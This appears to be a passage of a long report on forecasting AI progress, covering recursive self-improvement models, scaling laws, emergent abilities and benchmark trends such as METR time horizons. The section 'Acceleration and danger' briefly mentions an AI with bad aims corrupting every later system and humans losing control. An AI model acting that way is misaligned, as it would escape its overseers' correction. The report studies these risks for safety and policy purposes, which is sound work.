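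If the equation held forever at r = 1.2 and β = 1, infinitely many doublings would fit into 7.7 years. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this. He also shows that the result depends on treating improvement as continuous. In practice, designing, training and testing each new system takes time, which he calls the generation time. If the generation time can't fall below some minimum, progress may still be faster than exponential, but it can't become infinite in a finite time.

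### Estimates of r

When software improves at a steady rate, the effect of growing research effort must exactly cancel the effect of new ideas getting harder to find. Then r equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort, and researchers can estimate both rates from historical data.

Cunningham and his co-authors estimate research effort using figures from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, and other sources. Staff numbers at leading laboratories have grown two- to threefold a year, and the world's supply of AI chips about 3.3-fold. The team assumes that total research effort has tripled each year.

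Estimates of software progress vary more. The table shows the estimates the team collected from Hans Gundlach, Anson Ho, Parker Whitfill and their co-authors, with the value of r each would imply if effort tripled every year. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, when a model learns from a huge body of text.

| Estimate of software progress | Yearly growth | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and co-authors, pretraining of small models | 1.5-fold | 0.4 |
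| Gundlach and co-authors, pretraining of the largest models | 2.5-fold | 0.8 |
| Ho and co-authors, pretraining | 3-fold | 1.0 |
| Whitfill and co-authors, all stages | 3.5-fold | 1.1 |
| Ho, all stages | 10-fold | 2.1 |

The threshold of 1 is well inside this range, and the central estimate, which Cunningham and colleagues use, is exactly 1. The range is not a confidence interval, because the estimates cover different stages of training and different sizes of model. Researchers also cannot observe software progress directly, so they usually calculate it as the improvement that extra compute does not explain, but since 2024 few developers have published how much compute they used.

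There is better evidence that β is above zero, meaning that ideas get harder to find. Economists have found this in industries from farming to semiconductors, and studies of software show the same. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reached a similar conclusion about AI research, according to Noahpinion, in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* A positive β makes an explosion less likely but doesn't rule one out, because r depends on whether β is larger than λ.

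### When AI does only part of the research

AI doesn't yet do all the research, so doubling software currently falls far short of doubling research effort. Cunningham and colleagues therefore multiply r by two more factors: how much a gain in software raises a model's capability, and how much a gain in capability raises research effort. Progress accelerates by itself if the product of all three is above 1.

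They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Judging by past models, gaining one point on the index takes about 15% more effective compute. With r = 1, research effort must rise by the same 15% per point to keep progress at a constant speed, and by more to accelerate it. One point is the gap between the successive Anthropic models Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. The loop would sustain an acceleration if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

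No one has measured this directly, so Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff said in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. On these numbers, each improvement leads to a little over half as much further improvement, and they conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration.

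They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, surveyed a broader group of technical workers and got answers of 1.4 to 2 times. At 1.4 times, the gain is only about 2% per point, and the loop is roughly seven times too weak. This is close to the estimate of the futurist Ramez Naam, who argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself.

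The result would reverse if software improves tenfold a year. In that case r is about 2.1, and the requirement falls from 15% to about 7% per point, below the 9% estimate. Plausible choices of data therefore put the loop either well below the threshold or slightly above it. In a July note for METR (2026), two of the economists called their calibration "very loose" and wrote that they could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. The team also thinks the gain per point has been rising, so even if 9% was the right average since early 2025, the latest models may be adding more.

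### Bottlenecks

AI researchers test their ideas by training models, which requires chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into experiments and other work that did not directly produce a released model, while only 10% went into final training runs. If progress depends on experiments and the number of chips stays the same, a million extra AI researchers would mostly be waiting for chips. The shortage would matter less if they could get by with smaller or better-chosen experiments. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how far labour can replace compute from how laboratories responded to changes in relative prices, but their results were inconclusive.

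Training compute could be a bottleneck too. Gundlach and his co-authors found that software has improved faster for large models than for small ones, which suggests that some new methods help only at large scale. If so, a brilliant AI researcher with a fixed number of chips might invent methods that nobody could yet use. But people may have found these methods because they were planning ever larger training runs, and might have found others if compute had stopped growing.

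Tasks that AI cannot do would have a similar effect. Suppose training involves two processes, each using half of the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts total compute to 55% of the original amount, and a further tenfold improvement cuts it only to 50.5%. Progress would speed up for a while and then stall until AI learned to improve the other process. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt and think something like it is very likely.

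Easy ideas may also run out. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that can pick only the low-hanging fruit. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, contestants in the NanoGPT speedrun, an open contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, made training 33 times faster in 82 steps. By METR's very uncertain estimate, each 1% gain took about 16 hours of human work, mostly on ideas that failed. METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve an already highly optimised version, and they made only small contributions.

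Revenue could loosen some of these constraints, because more capable models earn more money that developers can spend on chips and data. The stock of AI compute has doubled every seven months since 2022, according to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, this economic loop adds to the software loop, and together they can sustain an acceleration that software alone could not. But building data centres takes much longer than changing a program, and Americans are increasingly resisting their construction. Local opposition stopped at least 20 projects in the first three months of 2026.

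### How much of the research AI already does

Most of the available figures come from the companies themselves. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, Anthropic reports that Claude writes 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before it released a preview of its programming tool Claude Code in early 2025. Its engineers also merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. But lines of code are a poor measure of research, since a program can be long without being useful.

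Anthropic has also compared Claude with the company's human researchers at deciding what to do next in AI research. Its Mythos Preview model made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for models from 2025. Naam describes another Anthropic chart in which Claude collaborates on or leads more than 90% of research and development tasks but completes none alone.

OpenAI also uses AI heavily in its research, but its models still need some human help. The company reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. An OpenAI chart reproduced by Willison (2026) shows the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. But Naam notes that on research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, the models succeeded without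 human help only 86% of the time. If the outcomes were independent, a chain of ten such tasks would succeed without help about 22% of the time.

Productivity surveys come closest to measuring what the equation needs, but they are also the least reliable measure. METR reviewed a survey in an Anthropic risk report in May 2026 and concluded that it provided little evidence about overall risk. METR criticised the small sample and the framing, and noted that people find it hard to answer such questions accurately. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that by October, Anthropic employees who used the company's best internal model said in informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive, but METR found that the company's models were improving only about twice as fast as before. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026)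 reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same amount.

AI companies could measure much more than they publish, although AI research has no equivalent of the tiny uranium samples from which physicists measured their constants. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to report how fast software efficiency is growing inside their laboratories, how research spending is split between people, experiments and AI labour, and what share of technical advances AI produces. The most informative test would be to randomly assign extra researchers or compute to different teams and compare their progress. Cunningham and colleagues concede that this would be expensive, and suggest asking managers as a cheaper substitute.

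### Recognising the crossing

Even with better data, a regulator could not find this threshold by testing a single model. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, describes the research loop with a reproduction number, like the number of people each patient infects in an epidemic. This number is the boost that a gain in capability gives to later research, multiplied by the fraction that survives review, testing and training, and divided by the rate at which research gets harder. Small gains grow from one development cycle to the next if the number is above 1, and fade if it is below 1.

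In Burtsev's basic model, spending more money or hiring more people speeds up progress without changing this number. Progress can therefore be very fast while the number is below 1. It can also look ordinary when the number is just above 1, because the amplification is still too weak to detect. At a value of 1.2, a gain can grow by at most 20% per development cycle, however fast the research is. Finding out whether the number is above 1 requires measurements over several generations of models, so the evidence may arrive well after the number has passed 1. Anthropic's twofold speed-up is compatible with a number below or above 1.

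Whether progress seems to speed up also depends on the scale used to measure it. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose Elo ratings have risen in a roughly straight line. Each equal gain in Elo multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent by the same factor, so the same progress looks exponential on a graph of the odds. The shape of a graph of general AI benchmark scores also depends on the choice of scale, but the product that Cunningham and colleagues calculate does not.

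The loop can also span several companies, because they learn from each other's papers, hire each other's staff and use each other's tools. Suppose each improvement at either of two companies leads to 0.7 further improvements there and 0.4 at the other. Each improvement then leads to 1.1 more in total, so the two companies together can sustain the process, although neither could alone. An inspector who checked each company separately would conclude that both were below the threshold.

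### Acceleration and danger

The equation describes how fast software becomes more efficient, so an r above 1 is not itself a catastrophe. Ord points out that the result would be an explosion of cheap AI labour rather than of intelligence. Cunningham and colleagues think acceleration is more likely at first in work that a computer can check easily, such as programming and mathematics, than in the broader abilities that affect the rest of the economy. The acceleration could also be temporary. In Burtsev's model, research gets harder as the current approach nears its limits, and the reproduction number eventually falls below 1 again unless someone discovers a better approach.

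AI can be dangerous even if r is below 1. If a certain level of software is enough to help terrorists build a biological weapon, developers will still reach it at r = 0.8, only later than at r = 1.2. The equation gives the time between two levels of software, but it can't be used to determine which level is dangerous.

Faster progress matters because it leaves less time to build safeguards. Ord adds that larger jumps between models would deprive society of the chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful systems cause, and that a single AI with bad aims could corrupt every system that came after it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that full self-improvement might increase the risk of humans losing control. Ord's list of possible restrictions includes a limit on how much capabilities may rise per month, which a regulator could enforce without knowing r.

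## Training experiments on whether abilities appear suddenly

Physicists could learn about a large uranium sphere from a thin film of uranium because the constants they measured did not change with size. AI developers want to learn about large models from small ones in the same way. They train many small models, fit a curve to the results and extend it to a model that would cost thousands of times more. This method predicts a model's average error well, but it is much less reliable for the particular abilities that danger depends on.

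### What scaling laws predict

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. It gives every possible token a probability. Its loss at that point is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. The loss is 0 if that probability was 100%, about 0.7 if it was 50%, and about 4.6 if it was 1%. Researchers average these values over a large body of text.

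Jared Kaplan and his colleagues reported in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that the average loss falls along a regular curve as models get bigger, see more text and use more compute. A formula that describes such a curve is called a scaling law. Its basic form is

L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α)

where C is the compute, the number of parameters or the amount of data. L∞ is a floor that the loss approaches but never reaches, and researchers choose A and α to fit the results. If α were 0.05, using ten times as much compute would remove about 11% of the gap between the loss and its floor, and using a thousand times as much would remove about 29%. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, confirms that α is small in many experiments. It also warns that the slope differs between experiments, so the formula is a local description of data and not a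 theorem.

A more detailed version separates the number of parameters, N, from the number of training tokens, D:

L(N, D) = E + a/N^x + b/D^y

Training compute is roughly proportional to N times D, so a developer with a fixed budget can use this formula to choose between a larger model and more text. Kaplan's group concluded that parameters should grow much faster than data. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and his co-authors found that both should grow at the same rate, so companies that had followed Kaplan's advice had trained their models on too little text.

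Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, examined why such fits go wrong. They estimated a law from models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on one with 268 million. The result depended mostly on how carefully they tuned the hyperparameters, which are settings a developer chooses before training, such as how far to adjust the parameters at each step. With only 4 combinations of settings at each size, they could see no law. With 64 the law was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate.

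That prediction was for a model about eight times larger than any used in the fit. When Lourie and colleagues compared several independent fits, the curves agreed near the data but diverged farther from it, mainly because each fit gave a different value for the floor. Small models are too far above the floor to show where it is.

### What the average leaves out

Suppose that one token in every 10,000 is the answer to an arithmetic problem, and that a model goes from giving the right answer a 10% probability to giving it almost 100%. The loss on those tokens falls by about 2.3, but the average loss over all tokens falls by only about 0.0002, which is too small a change to reveal on the loss curve that the model has learned arithmetic.

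Researchers have therefore tried to predict performance on specific tasks from the loss. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study of this kind. Performance improved smoothly enough to fit a simple formula on only 18 of them (39%). On other tasks, performance got worse as models grew, changed direction partway, was too noisy to use, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then jumped.

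Small details of an experiment could also change the pattern. Two research groups had ten of the tasks in common, and the trends looked different on three of them. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, one group's models improved steadily while the other's results went up and down. The groups had used different numbers of answer choices, among other differences. Lourie and colleagues drew on only two projects, and they say better techniques may make such predictions more reliable.

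Loss is still a good way to compare designs. In their 2026 paper, Lourie and colleagues rely on a finding that models trained on the same data have similar abilities whenever they have the same loss, even if their designs differ. A company can therefore pick the design that reaches a given loss most cheaply without knowing what a model with that loss will be able to do, but a regulator worried about a particular ability needs to know whether the model will have it.

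### The dispute over emergent abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of cases in which performance rose sharply. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. Typically, models over a wide range of sizes do no better than guessing, and models above that range do much better. The table lists some of the cases, with the training compute of the model in which each ability appeared.

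| Ability | Model | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Adding 8-digit numbers, after training to write out the working | LaMDA (Google) | 9 × 10^19 |
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 2.3 × 10^22 |
| Gaining from step-by-step reasoning on mathematical word problems | LaMDA | 1.3 × 10^23 |
| Beating chance on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10^23 |
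| Judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM (Google) | 2.5 × 10^24 |

The last case shows that experts can misread a failure. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on that task when given a single example. Its developers suggested that the model's basic design might be the cause and proposed trying another. Google later trained PaLM, which had much the same design, with about eight times as much compute, and PaLM succeeded.

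The two arithmetic cases show that an ability doesn't have one fixed threshold. LaMDA learned to add 8-digit numbers with about 1/250 of the compute GPT-3 needed to add 3-digit ones, because researchers had trained LaMDA to write down the intermediate steps. Wei and colleagues themselves said that the scale at which an ability appears can change, for example with better data.

In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that much of the apparent suddenness of emergent abilities came from how researchers scored the answers. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts, sharp jumps appear with all-or-nothing measures, such as whether an answer exactly matches the correct one, but the same models improve smoothly when the measure gives partial credit.

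For example, suppose an answer takes ten independent steps and counts as correct only if every step is correct. The success rate for the whole answer is then the per-step success rate raised to the tenth power.

| Success rate on each step | Average number of correct steps | Chance that all ten are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 8.0 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 9.0 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 90% |

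If a model's average slowly rose from 8 to 9.9 correct steps out of ten, a researcher who counted only perfect answers would see it go from usually failing to usually succeeding. A weaker model that got each step right half the time would give a perfect answer about 0.1% of the time, so it would seem to have no ability at all.

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. On six of their tasks, small models gave the right answer a steadily higher probability as their size increased, even while their accuracy stayed near chance. But they did not think scoring explained everything. Some jumps occurred on tasks where the model only had to pick a category, not produce a long answer, and they could not use the smooth measure to predict the scale at which accuracy would rise. Schaeffer and his co-authors also allowed for exceptions, as Hong and Hong (2025) acknowledge in *Evidence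 of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*. About 8% of the most abrupt tasks in BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 benchmarks, stayed abrupt under smoother scoring.

### When harm depends on every step

If an attack works only when every step works, the score that matters is all-or-nothing, without partial credit, because nine correct steps out of ten may cause no harm. The number of successful attacks could then rise steeply while the underlying skill improved gradually. Schaeffer's argument offers some hope of predicting this rise, since a developer who measured the separate steps could calculate when whole attacks would start to succeed.

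The calculation would be sensitive to error, as the critical mass calculation was. With ten steps, a small percentage error in the per-step rate becomes about ten times as large in the result. If the true rate is between 0.94 and 0.96, the chance of overall success is between 54% and 66%. With a hundred steps, it is between about 0.2% and 1.7%.

Real steps are rarely independent, and people can correct mistakes. If someone can notice each failed step and have the model retry it once, a per-step success rate of 0.80 becomes 0.96, and overall success rises from 11% to 66%. A program crash is easy to notice, but a failed laboratory procedure may go unnoticed for weeks. The same model could therefore be past the danger threshold for one kind of attack and well short of it for another.

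### Identical models with different abilities

Most graphs of emergence show one model at each size, because training is expensive. For *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, a number that determines the starting values of the parameters and the order of the training examples.

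In one experiment, researchers trained models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. They trained 200 models of each size, each with a different random seed. At many sizes the results fell into two clusters: some models solved the longer sums well, and others failed almost completely. The share in the successful cluster rose gradually with model size. A researcher who had trained only one model of each size might have seen either a sudden jump or a steady improvement, depending on the seeds.

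The experiment also had a real threshold. No model below a minimum size could solve the longer sums, and the cluster of successful models appeared abruptly once models had three layers of processing. But most models began to succeed only at larger sizes, so an estimate of the minimum based on typical models would have been too high.

Zhao and colleagues tested whether all-or-nothing scoring had caused the split. They replaced exact-match scoring with a smooth measure, the model's loss on the worst token of each answer, and the two clusters remained. This counts against the view that smoother scoring always makes emergence disappear.

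They also tested real language models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, with about 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. Training them from scratch many times would have cost too much, so the researchers reset the final part of each model to random values 80 times and trained each resulting copy further on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mixture, most copies of the smaller model scored close to zero. At 10%, some copies still scored close to zero, while others scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. At higher shares, all 80 copies about matched or beat guessing. The larger model did so consistently at 10%.

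Much of this split reflected whether a copy had learned to answer in the multiple-choice format, which is a modest ability. Still, the average training losses of the same 80 copies formed a single smooth hump, with no sign of two groups.

A company usually trains its largest model once. If 10% of such runs would produce a dangerous ability, the company probably won't see it, but a rival that trains a model the same way might. Even with ten runs, there is about a 35% chance that none would produce the ability. When small models fail a test, that is also weak evidence that models of their size can't pass it.

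### A mechanism behind the jumps

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines what changes inside a model when an ability appears. In a language model, components called attention heads determine how much each earlier token influences the processing of the current one. An attention pattern is sparse if only a few earlier tokens matter.

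The researchers used Pythia, a family of models whose developers have published copies saved throughout training. They studied five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs per size, each using a different random seed. One task was to continue a repeated sequence. For example, after the digits 1 to 9 and then 1 to 8, the model should predict 9. Some of the smaller models never learned this, but all ten runs did at both 160 million and 410 million parameters. Larger models learned it earlier on average. Within a single run, the probability of the right answer stayed very low and then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next.

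At that moment, several attention heads stopped spreading their attention almost evenly and began following a clear pattern, with some attending to the previous token and others to the token the model needed to copy. To test whether this change caused the jump, the researchers took the attention patterns of 16 heads from a copy of the model saved just after the jump and imposed them on a copy saved just before. The earlier copy could then do most of what the later one could, so the rest of what the model needed was evidently already in place.

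In artificial tasks where the researchers knew the right pattern, longer inputs made the pattern harder to learn, and some patterns became impossible to learn with the training available. Nudging the attention heads towards the right pattern let the model learn one such task almost immediately. These experiments explain how an ability can appear suddenly while a model's average loss falls smoothly. They covered only simple abilities in small models, so they don't prove that hacking or biological skills appear in the same way.

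### Forecasting an ability before it appears

If an internal change comes before an ability, a developer might use it as a warning, much as Fermi's group used the neutron count in Chicago. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tried this with induction, the ability to notice that a passage is repeating and predict that it will continue as before. Researchers already knew that attention heads attending to the previous token form before the heads that perform induction, called induction heads.

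Howe trained 30 two-layer models on an artificial language, using identical settings but different seeds. The models acquired induction after 5,650 to 7,400 training steps. The earlier heads appeared a median of 975 steps before that, or about 15% of a run. Models that formed these heads early also acquired induction early, with a rank correlation of 0.977, where 1 would be a perfect match. An alarm based on training loss ranked the runs equally well, but it gave a median warning of only 50 steps, when the jump had practically begun.

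A useful forecast also needs a margin of error. Howe used 15 of the runs to set a 300-step interval that should contain the true moment 90% of the time, and it did in all 15 other runs. He then fixed the rule and applied it to new models whose results did not yet exist. It succeeded in all 10 runs with a wider model and a language with less repetition, and in 9 out of 10 with a different language. He also trained models that could not acquire induction, because their text had no repetition or they had only one layer, and the rule produced no false alarms.

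He then looked for cases where the rule fails. In a new language where attending to the previous token was useful for other reasons, the early heads formed even in models that could never acquire induction, and the rule gave a false alarm in 10 out of 10 such runs. The false alarms disappeared when the rule also required an early sign of the ability in the model's behaviour. The gap of 975 steps also changed with the speed of training. Halving the learning rate, which controls how far each step adjusts the parameters, more than doubled the gap.

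But the ratio between the two times stayed fairly steady. Across 80 runs, induction typically appeared at about 1.19 times the step count of the warning. If the warning came at step 5,000, induction would be expected around step 5,950, and Howe's interval would run from 5,550 to 6,800. This version passed another blind test in 5 out of 5 runs.

Of the experiments here, this one is closest to Fermi's prediction in Chicago, but Howe gives several reasons why it does not yet carry over to the largest models. Nobody knows the internal precursors of most dangerous abilities. Leading companies train each large model once, so they have neither similar runs for calibrating the forecast nor runs in which the ability cannot form. A change in the training method can make the old calibration useless. And nobody can explain the ratio of 1.19, whereas Fermi's group had a theory behind their prediction.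 Howe also did the study alone, on a single graphics card, and registered his predictions in his own public repository rather than with a third party.

### Using expert solutions as a guide

A different approach requires no knowledge of a model's internal workings. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, gave models solutions written by experts and measured how well the models predicted each next token. A model that cannot solve a problem may still predict the right next step when given the steps before it, so researchers can measure these predictions while the model's test score is still at chance.

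They computed 80 such measures. These included how often the expert's token was among the model's top few guesses, with more weight on rare tokens or on points where the model was uncertain. For OLMo-3-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, they fitted a power law to data from the early part of pretraining and extended it to about four times the compute. The average error was 3% of the measure's total range over training.

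They also used the first 80,000 training steps to forecast accuracy on ten multiple-choice benchmarks at 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as many. The typical error (the root mean square, averaged over the benchmarks) was 2.4 percentage points for forecasts that used expert solutions, compared with 5.9 for forecasts from loss and 5.5 for forecasts from compute. No method was best on every benchmark. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages, the forecast using expert solutions was off by 0.3 points and the loss forecast by 9.4, but on an easy science test the errors were 4.9 and 0.1 points, respectively.

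These results are more relevant to current systems than experiments on two-layer models, but the forecasts all followed a single model through its training. Patel and colleagues did not show that the same curves would predict a larger model's abilities, and they did not test agentic tasks, in which a model takes many actions towards a goal. A developer can use the method only for a task that somebody has already thought of and written solutions for. Solutions to a weapons task might be dangerous to keep.

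### Changes after pretraining

Most of the research on scaling concerns pretraining, but the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that improvements increasingly come from post-training, the techniques developers apply after the initial training. It also found that models made large gains on complex reasoning tasks when they could use more compute to work through intermediate steps before answering.

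In reinforcement learning, an important form of post-training, a model attempts many tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text, so it may not change much when a model gets better at reaching a goal. Patel and colleagues compared 18 reasoning models from six families, covering six kinds of post-training. The models' ranking by loss on ordinary web text correlated weakly (0.36) with their ranking on six hard benchmarks. The correlation reached 0.81 for measures based on expert solutions.

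Post-training also brings in new data. Models with equal loss have similar abilities only if they were trained on the same text, so a law fitted to one data mixture may not hold after training on millions of programming problems. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, discusses the abilities that come with size separately from those that models gain from reinforcement learning and from searching for answers.

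Better error correction could have an especially large effect. In the ten-step example, one retry for each failed step raised overall success from 11% to 66%. A model that learns to check its own work could improve by a similar amount, even if its first attempts at each step were no better. Tools can have the same effect, since a model that can run a program and see the error message doesn't have to get the program right the first time. Because users can often choose the tools and the amount of reasoning, a system may gain abilities after release without further training.

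Post-training can be predictable once it is under way. Patel and colleagues found in their experiments that their measures followed smooth curves during post-training too, and they could predict almost twice as far ahead with an average error of 3.8% of the range. Such forecasts cover more of the same training, but not techniques that nobody has invented yet.

Further training can also serve as an early test. Zhao and colleagues cite work by Charlie Snell and co-authors, who found that training models directly on a task can make an emergent ability appear at a smaller size. A developer could train small models on a worrying task to find out whether the ability is close to appearing in larger ones. The developer would again have to name the task first.

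### What developers can forecast

The table compares the forecasts that worked. None of them went from small models to a specific dangerous ability in a much larger one.

| Forecast | Where it worked | What the researchers needed beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | From models of up to 34 million parameters to one of 268 million | The same data and design, and thorough tuning at every size |
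| Moment at which induction appears | Two-layer models, with roughly the last sixth of the wait as warning | A known internal precursor and a set of similar runs |
| Accuracy on ten multiple-choice benchmarks | One model of 7 billion parameters, 18 times further into its training | The tasks, expert solutions and early copies of the model |

Before a large training run starts, a developer can therefore forecast average loss with some confidence, and may be able to forecast scores on tasks that have scaled smoothly so far. Better forecasts of specific abilities become possible once the run is under way, so the most useful warnings may come after the developer has committed most of the money. These methods cannot forecast abilities that nobody has thought to test. Wei and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that people probably do not know the full range of tasks that existing models can perform.

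## How well trends and forecasts have predicted released models

People outside the AI companies cannot run training experiments on the largest models, but they can extend the trend in released models' scores over time and compare it with the scores of later models. These forecasts have predicted overall scores well for most of a year. They have been much less accurate on particular skills, including hacking, and have usually been too low.

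### How the two main measures work

A single benchmark can't track progress for long, because early models score close to zero on it and later ones close to 100%. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which Cunningham and colleagues used as their measure of capability, avoids this because it draws on many benchmarks (37, according to Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*). The underlying formula is an S-shaped curve:

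expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A computer searches for the values that best reproduce all the known scores. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch chose them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

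METR's time horizon uses human working time instead. METR pays people to do tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs AI models on the same tasks and fits a curve to their success rates:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

In this formula, t is the time a person needs for the task, b is the steepness of the curve, and h is the 50% time horizon, the value of t at which the chance of success is one half. A horizon of 16 hours means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person 16 hours, not that the model works for 16 hours. If b is 1, the same model succeeds 80% of the time on four-hour tasks, and 98% of the time only on tasks of about 20 minutes.

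### Extending the trends

The best score on the Epoch index rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, almost twice as fast as before. Epoch AI found a smaller, 40% acceleration in METR's series from October 2024. Both accelerations roughly coincide with the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train to work through intermediate steps before answering.

That rate has since held in a simple test. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November 2025. Adding 15 points a year gives 166 for early September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Astra scored 166, as Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. The match is partly luck, since the uncertainty range for Gemini's score alone is about 151.5 to 158.4.

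Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) is a more systematic test. Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of four data series and checked each curve against later models, mainly those released within the next six months. On three of the series, a pair of straight lines fit best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models had made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. A forecaster in early 2024 could have drawn only the line for non-reasoning models. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so Epoch could not determine a growth rate.

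The fourth series, from WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. In that test, models get five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. Epoch points out that the other three series focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning is easy to use because a computer can check the answers.

METR's estimates of the doubling time have fallen by about half as newer models entered the data.

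| METR's estimate | Data | Doubling time of the 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Models since 2019 | About 7 months |
| January 2026 | Models since 2023 | 131 days (4.3 months) |
| January 2026 | Models since 2024 | 89 days (2.9 months) |
| November 2026 | Recent models, with longer tasks | About 3.6 months |

In March 2026 METR corrected its method and lowered its estimates of recent models' time horizons by up to 20%, so the last two rows don't show a slowdown.

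A forecast depends heavily on the doubling time it assumes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of about one hour, and reaching a 40-hour working week from there takes 5.3 doublings. At seven months per doubling, models would have reached it in the spring of 2028, and at four months, in late 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR found Astra and other recent models had reached about a working week. Astra came out 18 months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, about half the wait that the seven-month trend predicted. METR had warned in its first paper that progress might have sped up in 2024, but nobody could yet tell whether the faster pace would last.

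The measurements at the two ends of that comparison also differ. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues say in METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), that abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer tasks, whose human completion times are estimates, and others that require judgement. In one of these, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In another, models were worse than people at rating philosophical arguments.

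Other evidence from real work also suggests that models can do less than benchmarks and trends imply. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two with the highest scores on its index. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI's and Google's data on internal use that models manage much shorter tasks in practice than METR's trend implies. He adds that in OpenAI's data, the length of tasks that models complete with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than in the extrapolations.

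The comparison is somewhat biased against the trend, because employees choose which tasks to give a model and may choose harder ones as it improves. But an attack on a real target is also messy work with no automatic check on each step. A forecast based on METR's original kind of task could therefore predict danger too early, even if it predicts the test scores correctly.

### Jumps on single benchmarks

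Scores on some individual tests have risen much faster than the index. ARC-AGI-3 measures how efficiently a system learns to solve unfamiliar puzzle environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the highest score among leading models was 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July, and Astra scored 62.7% in September with the same kind of neutral software around the model. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* notes that Astra scored 99.9% with a different software layer, which other developers cannot use. Because the model was the same, the 37-point difference came entirely from the software.

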